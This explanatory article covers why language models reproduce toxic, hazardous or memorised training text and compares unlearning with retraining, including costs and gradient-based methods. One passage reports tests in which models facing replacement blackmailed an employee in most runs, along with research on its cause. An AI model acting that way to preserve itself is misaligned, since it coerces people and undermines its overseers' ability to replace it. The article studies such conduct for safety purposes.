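# Undesired training data: why models produce outputs their trainers reject, and whether to remove the knowledge afterwards or retrain

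## How training on web text produces outputs the trainer rejects

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the text these models learn from comes from the public web, which contains encyclopaedia articles and virology papers along with abuse, pirated novels and people's phone numbers. Undesired training data is the part of this text whose effects the developer does not want in the finished model.

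A developer who finds such effects can train a new model from scratch on a cleaner corpus, which repeats the most expensive stage of development. Unlearning, which alters the existing model to remove the knowledge or capability in question, is cheaper, but researchers disagree about how much it actually removes. Choosing between the two requires knowing how the undesired material gets into a model.

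### From web crawl to released model

Web text for training usually comes from a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies web pages at regular intervals and publishes them for anyone to use. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025). Cleaned-up versions of its data, such as C4 and FineWeb, are now standard in pretraining.

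Few developers publish the rest of their training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents every stage for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developers assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion. They then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, heavy in mathematics, code and instructions, followed by training on 50 or 100 billion tokens to let the models handle longer texts.

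The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026) describes runs of the usual steps on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the replies in a collection of example conversations. Preference optimisation raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt (eight in these runs), a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. Developers also use these steps to teach a model to refuse some requests.

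After release, a company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can monitor what users send and block what the model returns. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the parameters and train them further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open models. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so the people who have them keep whatever the model learned in pretraining.

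### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining adjusts the parameters to reduce a single number, the next-token loss. Take a context c, meaning the text so far. Let p(w | c) be the share of cases in which token w follows c in the corpus, and q(w | c) the probability the model gives to w. The model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the corpus, the loss in context c is the cross-entropy of p and q:

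H(p, q) = −Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c)

Replace log q with log p − log (p / q), and the sum splits in two:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w | c) log p(w | c) + Σ p(w | c) log [p(w | c) / q(w | c)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, the entropy of p, depends only on the corpus. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes this entropy to the many possible choices human writers have for the next word, and no model's loss can fall below it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since training can change only the second term, the parameters that minimise the loss are exactly those that minimise the divergence, a result that *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a formal proposition for whole strings. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's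 conditional distribution matches that of the corpus.

The formula has no term for the trainer's approval. If 1% of the continuations in the corpus for some context are abusive, the ideal predictor gives abuse a probability of 1% there, and a million samples from it will contain about 10,000 abusive ones. A model that gives abuse only 0.1%, and keeps the proportions among the other continuations unchanged, has a loss in that context about 0.014 nats higher (the nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The increase is small, but it pushes the model back towards 1% during training. A model that gave abuse zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time an abusive continuation appeared.

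Some pages, however, contain little but abuse. Where 90% of continuations are abusive, the ideal predictor assigns abuse a probability of 90%, and lowering that to 0.1% would raise the expected loss by about 5.9 nats, some four hundred times as much as in the 1% context. A model trained on a corpus with little abuse overall can therefore still produce it very often after an opening typical of such pages. Always choosing the most likely continuation instead of sampling would eliminate abuse in the 1% context but guarantee it in the 90% one.

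Real models show something like this pattern. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) gave six base models the openings of 10,376 web snippets and had each model continue them for 200 tokens. The combined text was labelled toxic 76% of the time when the opening was already toxic, and the continuation was toxic about 12% of the time when the opening was harmless or only touched on a sensitive subject. The 76% probably overstates how much toxicity the models added, because the label covered the opening as well. The researchers also cut the snippets at the point most likely to provoke a toxic continuation, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

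A real model doesn't reach the optimum. Its capacity is finite, and most of what users type isn't in the corpus, so it has to generalise from similar contexts. But as training succeeds, the divergence shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the entropy of the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out for context windows of any length. A better-trained model therefore fits the whole corpus more closely, including the objectionable parts.

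### What web corpora contain

Mendu and colleagues also audited the corpora, using GPT-4o with a detailed prompt to sort a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. "Toxic" pages promote or carry out a harm, while "topical" pages discuss one, as a news report or a clinical guideline does.

| Corpus | Toxic pages | of which sexual | of which self-harm | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
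| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

If the Common Crawl rate held for the November 2026 archive, it would contain roughly 90 million toxic pages. The cleaned corpora are not much cleaner by this measure. Keyword lists keep out a lot of pornography, but FineWeb has a larger share of pages that encourage self-harm than the raw crawl does. Both cleaned corpora also have a larger share of topical pages, which resemble toxic pages in vocabulary but which a developer would usually want to keep.

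These percentages depend heavily on the definition. An earlier study by Luccioni and Viviano, cited in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, put hate speech at 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues, who looked for intent to harm rather than keywords, classed 0.2% of pages as toxic for hate and violence. Their labeller also makes mistakes. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, it found 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic.

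*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) covers 11 open Chinese corpora and six Chinese snapshots of Common Crawl. Its method relies on how developers build a model's vocabulary. The procedure merges character strings that often occur together into single tokens, so a spam phrase that gets its own token must be common. Pollution was widespread but uneven across the open corpora. The Chinese pages in Common Crawl were highly polluted, and the mix of pollution changed over time. Token counts can miss toxicity, which usually depends on the sentence, and personal data, which usually depends on the combination of details in a record.

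### Hazardous knowledge, memorised text and undesired behaviour

Offensive language is the easiest undesired output to illustrate, but developers worry about a wider range, which falls into three kinds. Each kind relates differently to the training data, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

**Hazardous knowledge** is information that would help someone do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, most of it from the general web. The model correctly answered about 50% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology close to weapons work, where guessing earns 25%. The model was small and far from the state of the art, and the questions are harmless in themselves, but larger systems raise more serious concerns. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could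 not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain biological weapons. Much of the relevant text is dual-use, meaning that the same paper may serve a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. The knowledge also accumulates over many documents, none of which need be alarming alone.

**Memorised private or protected text** is training text that the model reproduces word for word. If a phrase appears only once in the corpus, followed by a person's email address, a model that minimised the training loss would complete the phrase with that address. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measured how often this happens with the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens that the paper estimates to contain 12.6 million email addresses. The researchers searched the corpus for personal details and checked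 a sample of the results by hand, which left 483 genuine ones. They then gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail. Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, completed 13.6% of the details exactly, and Pythia-160M, the smallest, completed 2.7%. The largest model reproduced email addresses most often, at almost 20%. An attacker without the original document would not have the exact preceding text, but even ten tokens of it often led the models to produce part of the detail.

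Post-training and a company's own safeguards do not reliably prevent such recitation. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of a Harry Potter novel near-verbatim, and Grok 3 70.3%, when simply asked to continue the text, although most attempts on other books yielded 10% or less. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that the memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when the paper was written.

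**Undesired behaviour** is behaviour, such as deceit or abuse, that the developer rejects regardless of the subject. Fortune (2025) reported on tests in which researchers placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and gave them compromising information about an employee. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and the other leading models in the report did so in 79% or 80%.

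Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later investigated the cause at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct and concluded that gaps in post-training were largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the test had the model act through software tools. They hypothesised that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In support of this, misaligned conduct was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and further training on documents about Anthropic's principles, with fictional stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This evidence shows that story-like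 text can shift the behaviour, but it does not identify the pretraining documents that produced it, which might only be ordinary novels that nobody would call undesired.

### An early attempt to change the target

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that pretraining teaches a model to imitate internet text, including text that people would not want it to write. The standard practice was to let the model learn from all of this text and correct it afterwards. They instead tried to bring human preferences into pretraining, and tested this on toxic language, personal information and Python code that violates the official style guide.

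Their most successful method, conditional training, keeps the undesired text in the corpus and labels it. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code, and the researchers insert a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model then trains with the ordinary next-token loss. Matching the corpus's conditional distribution still minimizes this loss, but the context now includes the marker, so a user who starts the text with "good" gets the distribution of text marked good. The average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's samples fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011. Performance on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same.

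The comparison with later correction is more relevant to the choice between repair and retraining. Korbak and colleagues took a model halfway through standard pretraining and applied the same labelling method to the remaining half of the data. On personal information, where a lower score is better, it scored 0.0018, against 0.0013 for the model that had seen labels from the start. The gap widened when the correction began later. They describe the usual practice as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior". The models were tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters, and so had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The tests covered only how the models wrote and whether they leaked personal information. For every method tried, adversarial prompts also kept raising the rate of bad outputs through all ten rounds of attack.

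Google later put similar markers into a fraction of the pretraining data for its PaLM 2 model, with good results for toxicity, as Korbak and colleagues note. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra synthetic documents about AI systems. Documents in which the AI misbehaves raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, while documents about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. This is controlled evidence for the mechanism that Kutasov and colleagues suspect, though the extra documents were artificial and more concentrated than AI stories are on the web. For hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues and others have returned to the simpler method of filtering the data before training.

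### Why refusal training leaves knowledge in place

Refusal training changes a model's outputs more than its stored knowledge. The developer supplies harmful requests together with refusals, and training raises the probability of refusing words after such requests. Forgetting the answer would not reduce the loss any further, so the parameters that encode it can stay much as they were. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internal activations of models before and after post-training. They ran a model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and on a false one that put Seattle there. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run one position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model's verdict from false towards true. Those positions show where the model stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before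 and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements, whereas the direction in the activations that governs refusal had changed. The statements were simple ones about cities, numbers and translations, so the result carries over to virology only by analogy. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite a long list of earlier work for a similar view, that models gain capabilities more or less indiscriminately in pretraining and post-training brings them out in a usable form. Experiments in which a little fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge are also consistent with this view.

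### Forget domains, retain domains and WMDP

Before removing knowledge from a model, a developer must define the forget domain, which the model should lack, and the retain domain, which it should keep. Rathi and Radford, for example, chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as a closely related part of the retain domain. This pairing is a stand-in for a harder one, since their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. It is difficult because the two domains overlap, and a method fails if it ruins biology in order to remove medicine.

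In privacy law and its technical literature, unlearning means deleting data. The forget set is a list of actual training records, the retain set is all the rest, and the goal is a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, contrast this with removing a capability, where both sets are collections of examples that need not come from the training data. In one of their experiments, the forget set was Korean text and the retain set was English text. In another, the model was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For either aim, the natural standard of comparison is a reference model trained from scratch without the undesired data, which Lee and colleagues call an oracle. They could build one only because their models were small. Building one for a frontier model would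 cost about as much as the model itself.

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a public way to measure dangerous knowledge and test methods of removing it. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Its designers sorted knowledge by hazard. General facts, such as what mitochondria do, are knowledge a model should keep. Instructions for making smallpox are too dangerous to include in a public test. WMDP's questions cover knowledge between these two levels, such as expert virology, including the techniques for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Such knowledge leads to, is closely related to, or is part of the dangerous kind, so the designers reasoned that a model without it would also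 lack much of the dangerous knowledge.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. However, they say a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

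## The case for removing knowledge after training instead of retraining

Developers can run tests such as WMDP only on a trained model, so by the time they find that it knows too much about virology, the most expensive stage of training is over. Supporters of unlearning start from this problem. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, expect unlearning to become a pivotal part of how developers manage a model over its lifetime.

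### Four premises

Many problems are discovered only after training. For example, testers find a dangerous capability, or someone learns that the model recites their personal details and asks the company to delete them. Filtering the training data would have helped earlier, but it doesn't change the model that customers are already using.

Liu and colleagues describe retraining as often impractical for large language models because training them is slow and expensive. Retraining also discards everything the model learned in the first run, including the majority that nobody objected to.

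Collecting examples of unwanted material is easier than sorting a whole corpus, because filtering requires a decision about every document, while unlearning needs only enough examples to show what the model should lose. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Ken Liu (2024) notes that just finding the material can be a lot of work, as with locating every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens. When Lee and colleagues removed Korean from small bilingual models, the standard unlearning methods used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, which was trained on 550 billion tokens, 0.01% would be 55 million tokens.

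Finally, users and jurisdictions want different things removed. A vaccine laboratory may need virology knowledge that a general chatbot should lack. A developer serving five groups with different restrictions would need five pretraining runs if it relied on filtering alone, but only one run and five edits if unlearning worked.

These premises favour unlearning only if the edited model is close enough to one that never saw the data. Computer scientists first achieved this, and proved that they had, in systems much simpler than language models.

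### Exact unlearning

The idea of removing knowledge after training began with deleting data. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, observed that a piece of data leaves traces in everything a system computes from it, which they called the data's lineage. Deleting the original file leaves those traces in place. They gave privacy and security as reasons to remove them. Other researchers had shown that a model for dosing the drug warfarin could leak patients' genetic markers, and an attacker who slips false records into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware until the effects of those records are removed. Cao and Yang also mention a colleague whose phone kept showing him news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" after he deleted a search that a friend had made on his laptop.

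One way to remove knowledge without retraining works for learning methods that use the training data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a detector estimates how often malicious scripts contain a certain command by dividing the number that contain it by the total number of malicious scripts. To forget a malicious script that contains the command, the developer subtracts 1 from both numbers and divides again. The result is exactly what training without that script would have produced. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to forget one polluted sample took over a day, while updating the sums took less than a second.

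Neural networks, including language models, don't reduce to a few sums. Training adjusts the parameters step by step, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so a record affects every update after it and no one can simply subtract its contribution at the end. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define success by comparison with retraining. Because training involves random choices, the same data can yield many different models. Suppose a developer trains on a data set D plus some extra data d, and then unlearns d. Unlearning is exact if each possible model is as likely to result as it would be if the developer had trained on D alone.

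Retraining from scratch without d meets this definition automatically. To reduce the computation this takes, a developer can divide the data into separate parts, called shards, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A record affects only the model trained on its shard, so deleting it means retraining that one model. The developer also trains on each shard slice by slice and saves the parameters before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last version saved before training on the record.

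With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method, SISA, handled eight deletion requests on a data set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On images of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points, though starting from an already trained network reduced the drop to about two. The speed-up was smaller partly because 39 requests spread at random over 20 shards affect about 17 of them on average, compared with about seven for eight requests, so the developer has to retrain nearly everything. In a simulated company whose users in some countries asked for deletion more often than others, grouping the data by the predicted likelihood of a request reduced the expected retraining.

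Sharding works poorly for language models. If a developer split a corpus of 550 billion tokens into 20 shards, each model would learn from only 27.5 billion, and the developer would have to run all 20 models on every prompt. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that developers also cannot apply sharding to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Exact unlearning thus requires preparation before training, which a developer who finds an unexpected problem in a finished model will not have done.

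### Deleting data and removing a capability

Ken Liu calls the deletion of data "access revocation", because a person or publisher withdraws the data, and calls the removal of a capability "model correction". One well-known model correction project tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. Liu and colleagues note that its target covered blog posts and news articles as well as the novels.

Removing data from a model and preventing unwanted outputs are separate goals, and a developer can achieve either without the other. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user who types in the person's address and other details may still get a correct guess about the person's health, because the model generalises from the others. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas can generate pictures of Mickey Mouse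 even though its training data contained no copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear. Conversely, a model trained never to give out an address may still have that address in its parameters.

This distinction weakens the usual assumption that retraining is the perfect solution. Retraining removes only the documents somebody identified, and no list of documents corresponds exactly to "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", one of Bogen and colleagues' examples. The capability survives if the filter removes too little, but the model loses much of chemistry if the filter removes everything related. Unlearning a capability starts from examples of the capability itself, so in principle it can affect knowledge the model pieced together from documents no filter would catch. Bogen and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They regard most unlearning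 methods for generative models as ways of suppressing outputs, and point out that these do not guarantee the unwanted output will never appear.

The forget set has a similar boundary problem. Ken Liu observes that a developer can easily supply a hundred sentences stating that Joe Biden was president, but the fact also appears in novels, text messages and many other places. Liu adds that it is unclear whether forgetting Biden should include forgetting the colour of his cat. A short list of examples therefore saves labour only if the method generalises from them correctly.

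### What the law can require

Deletion requests create the most concrete time pressure to remove knowledge without retraining. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for example when they withdraw consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014 under the court ruling that preceded the GDPR. Search engines could comply by removing entries from an index, but a language model has no comparable entry to remove.

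Machine-learning papers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models as well as the data. Bogen and colleagues call this reading very much open to debate, and consider deleting a whole model at one person's request an extreme interpretation. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and so not always outside the law. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. If a developer trained on data unlawfully, regulators can go as far as ordering it to erase the data set or the model itself.

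American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Neither case involved a large language model. Deleting one would destroy a far more valuable asset, so the developer would have a strong incentive to offer unlearning instead.

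A regulator does not have to accept removal after training in place of retraining. Bogen and colleagues expect that methods without a guarantee of removal would probably not suffice where a law explicitly requires the removal of training data. Removal is also difficult to prove, because two different data sets can produce the same model. For example, removing one of many points on a perfectly straight line leaves the fitted line unchanged. An inspector who sees only the parameters therefore cannot tell which data set the developer used, and Ken Liu notes that this may be true even after exact unlearning. The inspector would need records of the training process.

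### Approximate unlearning and its missing standard

Since exact unlearning is out of reach for most finished models, researchers try to get close to it. Ren and colleagues write the aim as a formula. Let p* be the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, and let P be the set of distributions that a given unlearning method can reach. The method should find

pᵤ = argmin D(p, p*), for p in P

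where D measures the distance between two distributions, as the KL divergence does. In words, the unlearned model should respond as much like the retrained reference model as possible, both on what it has forgotten and on everything else.

Some methods come with a proof that the distance stays below a chosen bound. Many of these proofs build on differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. But the proofs mostly cover models simpler than neural networks, and the guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate. Developers generally fine-tune language models in a way that could plausibly remove the knowledge, then test the result.

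A contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference tested how closely such methods could match retraining on a small problem. The organisers supplied an image network trained on faces, and secretly retrained 512 others without the faces to be forgotten. Entrants had to produce 512 unlearned networks that behaved like the retrained ones. Ken Liu reports that retraining scored about 0.19, the winner 0.12 and a simple baseline 0.06, where higher is better.

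The reference models for such a contest would be too expensive to train at frontier scale. Researchers can avoid this expense by adding the unwanted knowledge deliberately. In TOFU, a test that Liu also describes, they fine-tune a model on biographies of invented authors and then try to remove that knowledge, using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference. However, facts added in a short period at the end of training may be easier to remove than facts the model learned from many documents throughout pretraining.

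Even a perfect match with the reference model's outputs is too weak a standard when somebody can modify the model. Lee and colleagues trained one of their small models to copy the outputs of a retrained reference model until the two were almost indistinguishable on Korean and English text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the reference model. A new model with random parameters, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model, so the first copy's speed came from what remained in its old parameters. Ren and colleagues' formula compares only outputs, so it would give both copies the same score.

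### What removal and retraining cost

A standard approximation puts the compute for training at

C = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For O'Brien and colleagues' model, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, C is about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 20 million tokens to remove something would take about 8.3 × 10¹⁷, or 27,500 times less. A developer could try a hundred different settings and still spend less than half a per cent of the cost of retraining.

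The number of parameters cancels out of this ratio, so the saving depends only on how many tokens each run uses. For Olmo 3, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the same 20-million-token edit would take 1/295,000 of the computation needed to repeat pretraining. By this formula, a 20-million-token edit to a model with 500 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/380 of what it took to pretrain the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues caution that unlearning can still require a lot of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but by this formula that happens only if the method needs far more data.

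Frontier runs are much larger. Kaplan (2026) published the pretraining loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the release as saying that most of these models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds that the figure includes post-training. According to a reply to the post, the very largest may have used more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on its list, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Such estimates are often rough because Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores when developers publish too little to calculate it directly, as many do.

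We can convert operations into dollars by assuming that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about as many as an Nvidia H100 sustains in training, and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, 6.9 billion parameters, 20 million tokens | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 | $1.40 |
| Pretraining the same model on 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $40,000 |
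| Upper figure for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $170 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $870 million |

The costs in the table are illustrative, not what anyone actually paid. Frontier developers use newer chips on different terms, and the table leaves out staff, failed runs and the cost of testing the new model. The differences between the rows are large enough that correcting for these factors would not erase them.

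### Objections and replies

The table shows that the argument from cost depends on the model's size. Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs around $40,000, which a company or a well-funded university group can afford, so the cost of compute alone gives a developer little excuse for not retraining such a model before releasing its weights. But many people who need to change a small model did not train it. A hospital that has adapted someone else's open-weight model, for example, usually doesn't have the original training data and can't retrain the model without it, whatever its budget.

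Large developers train successors to their models anyway. Ken Liu suggests that a company could collect deletion requests and satisfy them all in its next scheduled retraining, perhaps by a deadline set in law. This would take almost no extra compute, since the company was already going to do the run. It works well for requests that can wait, but less well for a dangerous capability in a model that millions of people can use today. The GDPR also requires erasure without undue delay. The successor must be trained from scratch, because a model built by further training the old parameters would retain what they contain. Unlearning could be used until the successor is ready, but so could refusals and output filters, which companies already have.

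Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it, so they must finish removing the knowledge before then. Because they still have time to consider retraining at that stage, the argument that problems appear too late for retraining is much weaker for these models.

The more serious objection is that the cheap edit and the expensive retraining may not produce the same result. If fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge, the $1.40 in the table paid only for suppression, and comparing it with the price of a model that never learned the material is misleading. Defenders reply that suppression is often enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that privacy law may demand real removal, while blocking harmful knowledge may need only control over outputs. Ken Liu notes that people happily deploy models they judge safe enough without a formal guarantee. This argument is reasonable for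 a model on a company's own servers, where the company decides who may fine-tune it. It is much less convincing for hazardous knowledge in open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune those freely.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much compute a more durable edit would need. Their method adds random noise to the unlearned model's parameters and then trains the model to recover its earlier outputs. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method needed 60–80% of the compute of retraining. If that proportion held for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the edit would cost between $24,000 and $32,000 instead of $1.40, and the saving in compute would shrink from a factor of 27,500 to less than two. The developer would still not have to label the whole corpus.

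## How removal after training changes the model

The $1.40 edit is an ordinary fine-tuning run with an unusual objective. Normal training lowers the loss on all the text it uses, while unlearning treats two sets of text in opposite ways. Ren and colleagues write the usual objective as

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

Minimising the first term makes the model worse on the forget set, and minimising the second keeps its performance on the retain set close to what it was. λ sets the weight of the second term. Methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient difference and entropy maximisation change the model's output probabilities, while representation misdirection and circuit breaking change its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

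### Changing the output probabilities

Gradient ascent updates the model's parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas normal training lowers the loss. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with normal training on the retain set. Entropy maximisation instead trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on text from the forget set.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question about a virus and gives the correct option a probability of 0.6, a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, so training changes the probabilities by changing the scores. If p is the current probability of the correct option, gradient ascent lowers that option's score in proportion to 1 − p. Entropy maximisation, when it minimises the KL divergence from an even distribution, lowers the score in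 proportion to p − 0.25.

| Probability of correct answer | Loss | Downward push, gradient ascent | Downward push, entropy maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

Entropy maximisation stops when all four options have a probability of 0.25, which gives a loss of 1.39. If the target answer's probability, p, falls below 0.25, the gradient changes sign and raises it again. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point. The size of its gradient depends on 1 − p, as in normal training, where the gradient shrinks as the model improves and p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows as the model gets worse.

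Guessing on a four-option question gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25. Pushing the probability lower, even to one in a million, removes no more knowledge, and anyone who notices which option the model avoids can work out the answer. It also keeps changing parameters that the model uses to process other text. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that under gradient ascent the weights and gradients can grow without bound. In an experiment in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), gradient ascent without a retain term made the loss on retain text explode within tens of steps. The model's utility score fell to 0.000, and it produced only noise.

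*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training. The model learned a fact through many updates, each computed from the parameters at that point in training, whereas gradient ascent starts from the final parameters.

The difference between the two objectives also appears in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment. The model chose among about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. The loss on Korean text started at 3.47. At the settings the researchers selected, entropy maximisation raised it to 12.4, almost exactly the level of guessing. Gradient difference raised it to 35.1, which means that the model gave the correct Korean token a typical probability several billion times lower than random guessing would. The retain term still protected English well. The loss on English text rose from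 4.94 to 4.99 with entropy maximisation and to 5.08 with gradient difference.

Other researchers have tried to keep gradient ascent but make it fade. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ren and colleagues describe, compares the current probability p of the forget text with its original probability p₀. Its loss can be rewritten as

L_NPO = (2/β) ln [1 + (p/p₀)^β]

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start the push equals that of gradient ascent. With β = 1, it has fallen to 18% of gradient ascent's by the time p is a tenth of p₀, and it disappears as p approaches zero. *BLADE* (2026) modifies entropy maximisation in a similar spirit, and switches off the push on a token once the entropy reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum.

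Even the entropy objective is a proxy for the real goal of matching a model retrained without the undesired data. A model retrained without virology texts might still use common sense to rule out one of four options and give the correct answer a probability of 0.33. Entropy maximisation would train this common sense away too, because it pushes the model towards an even distribution rather than towards the retrained model's answers, which are unknown.

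### Misdirecting the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities out of its objective. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the objective as

L = E‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α E‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

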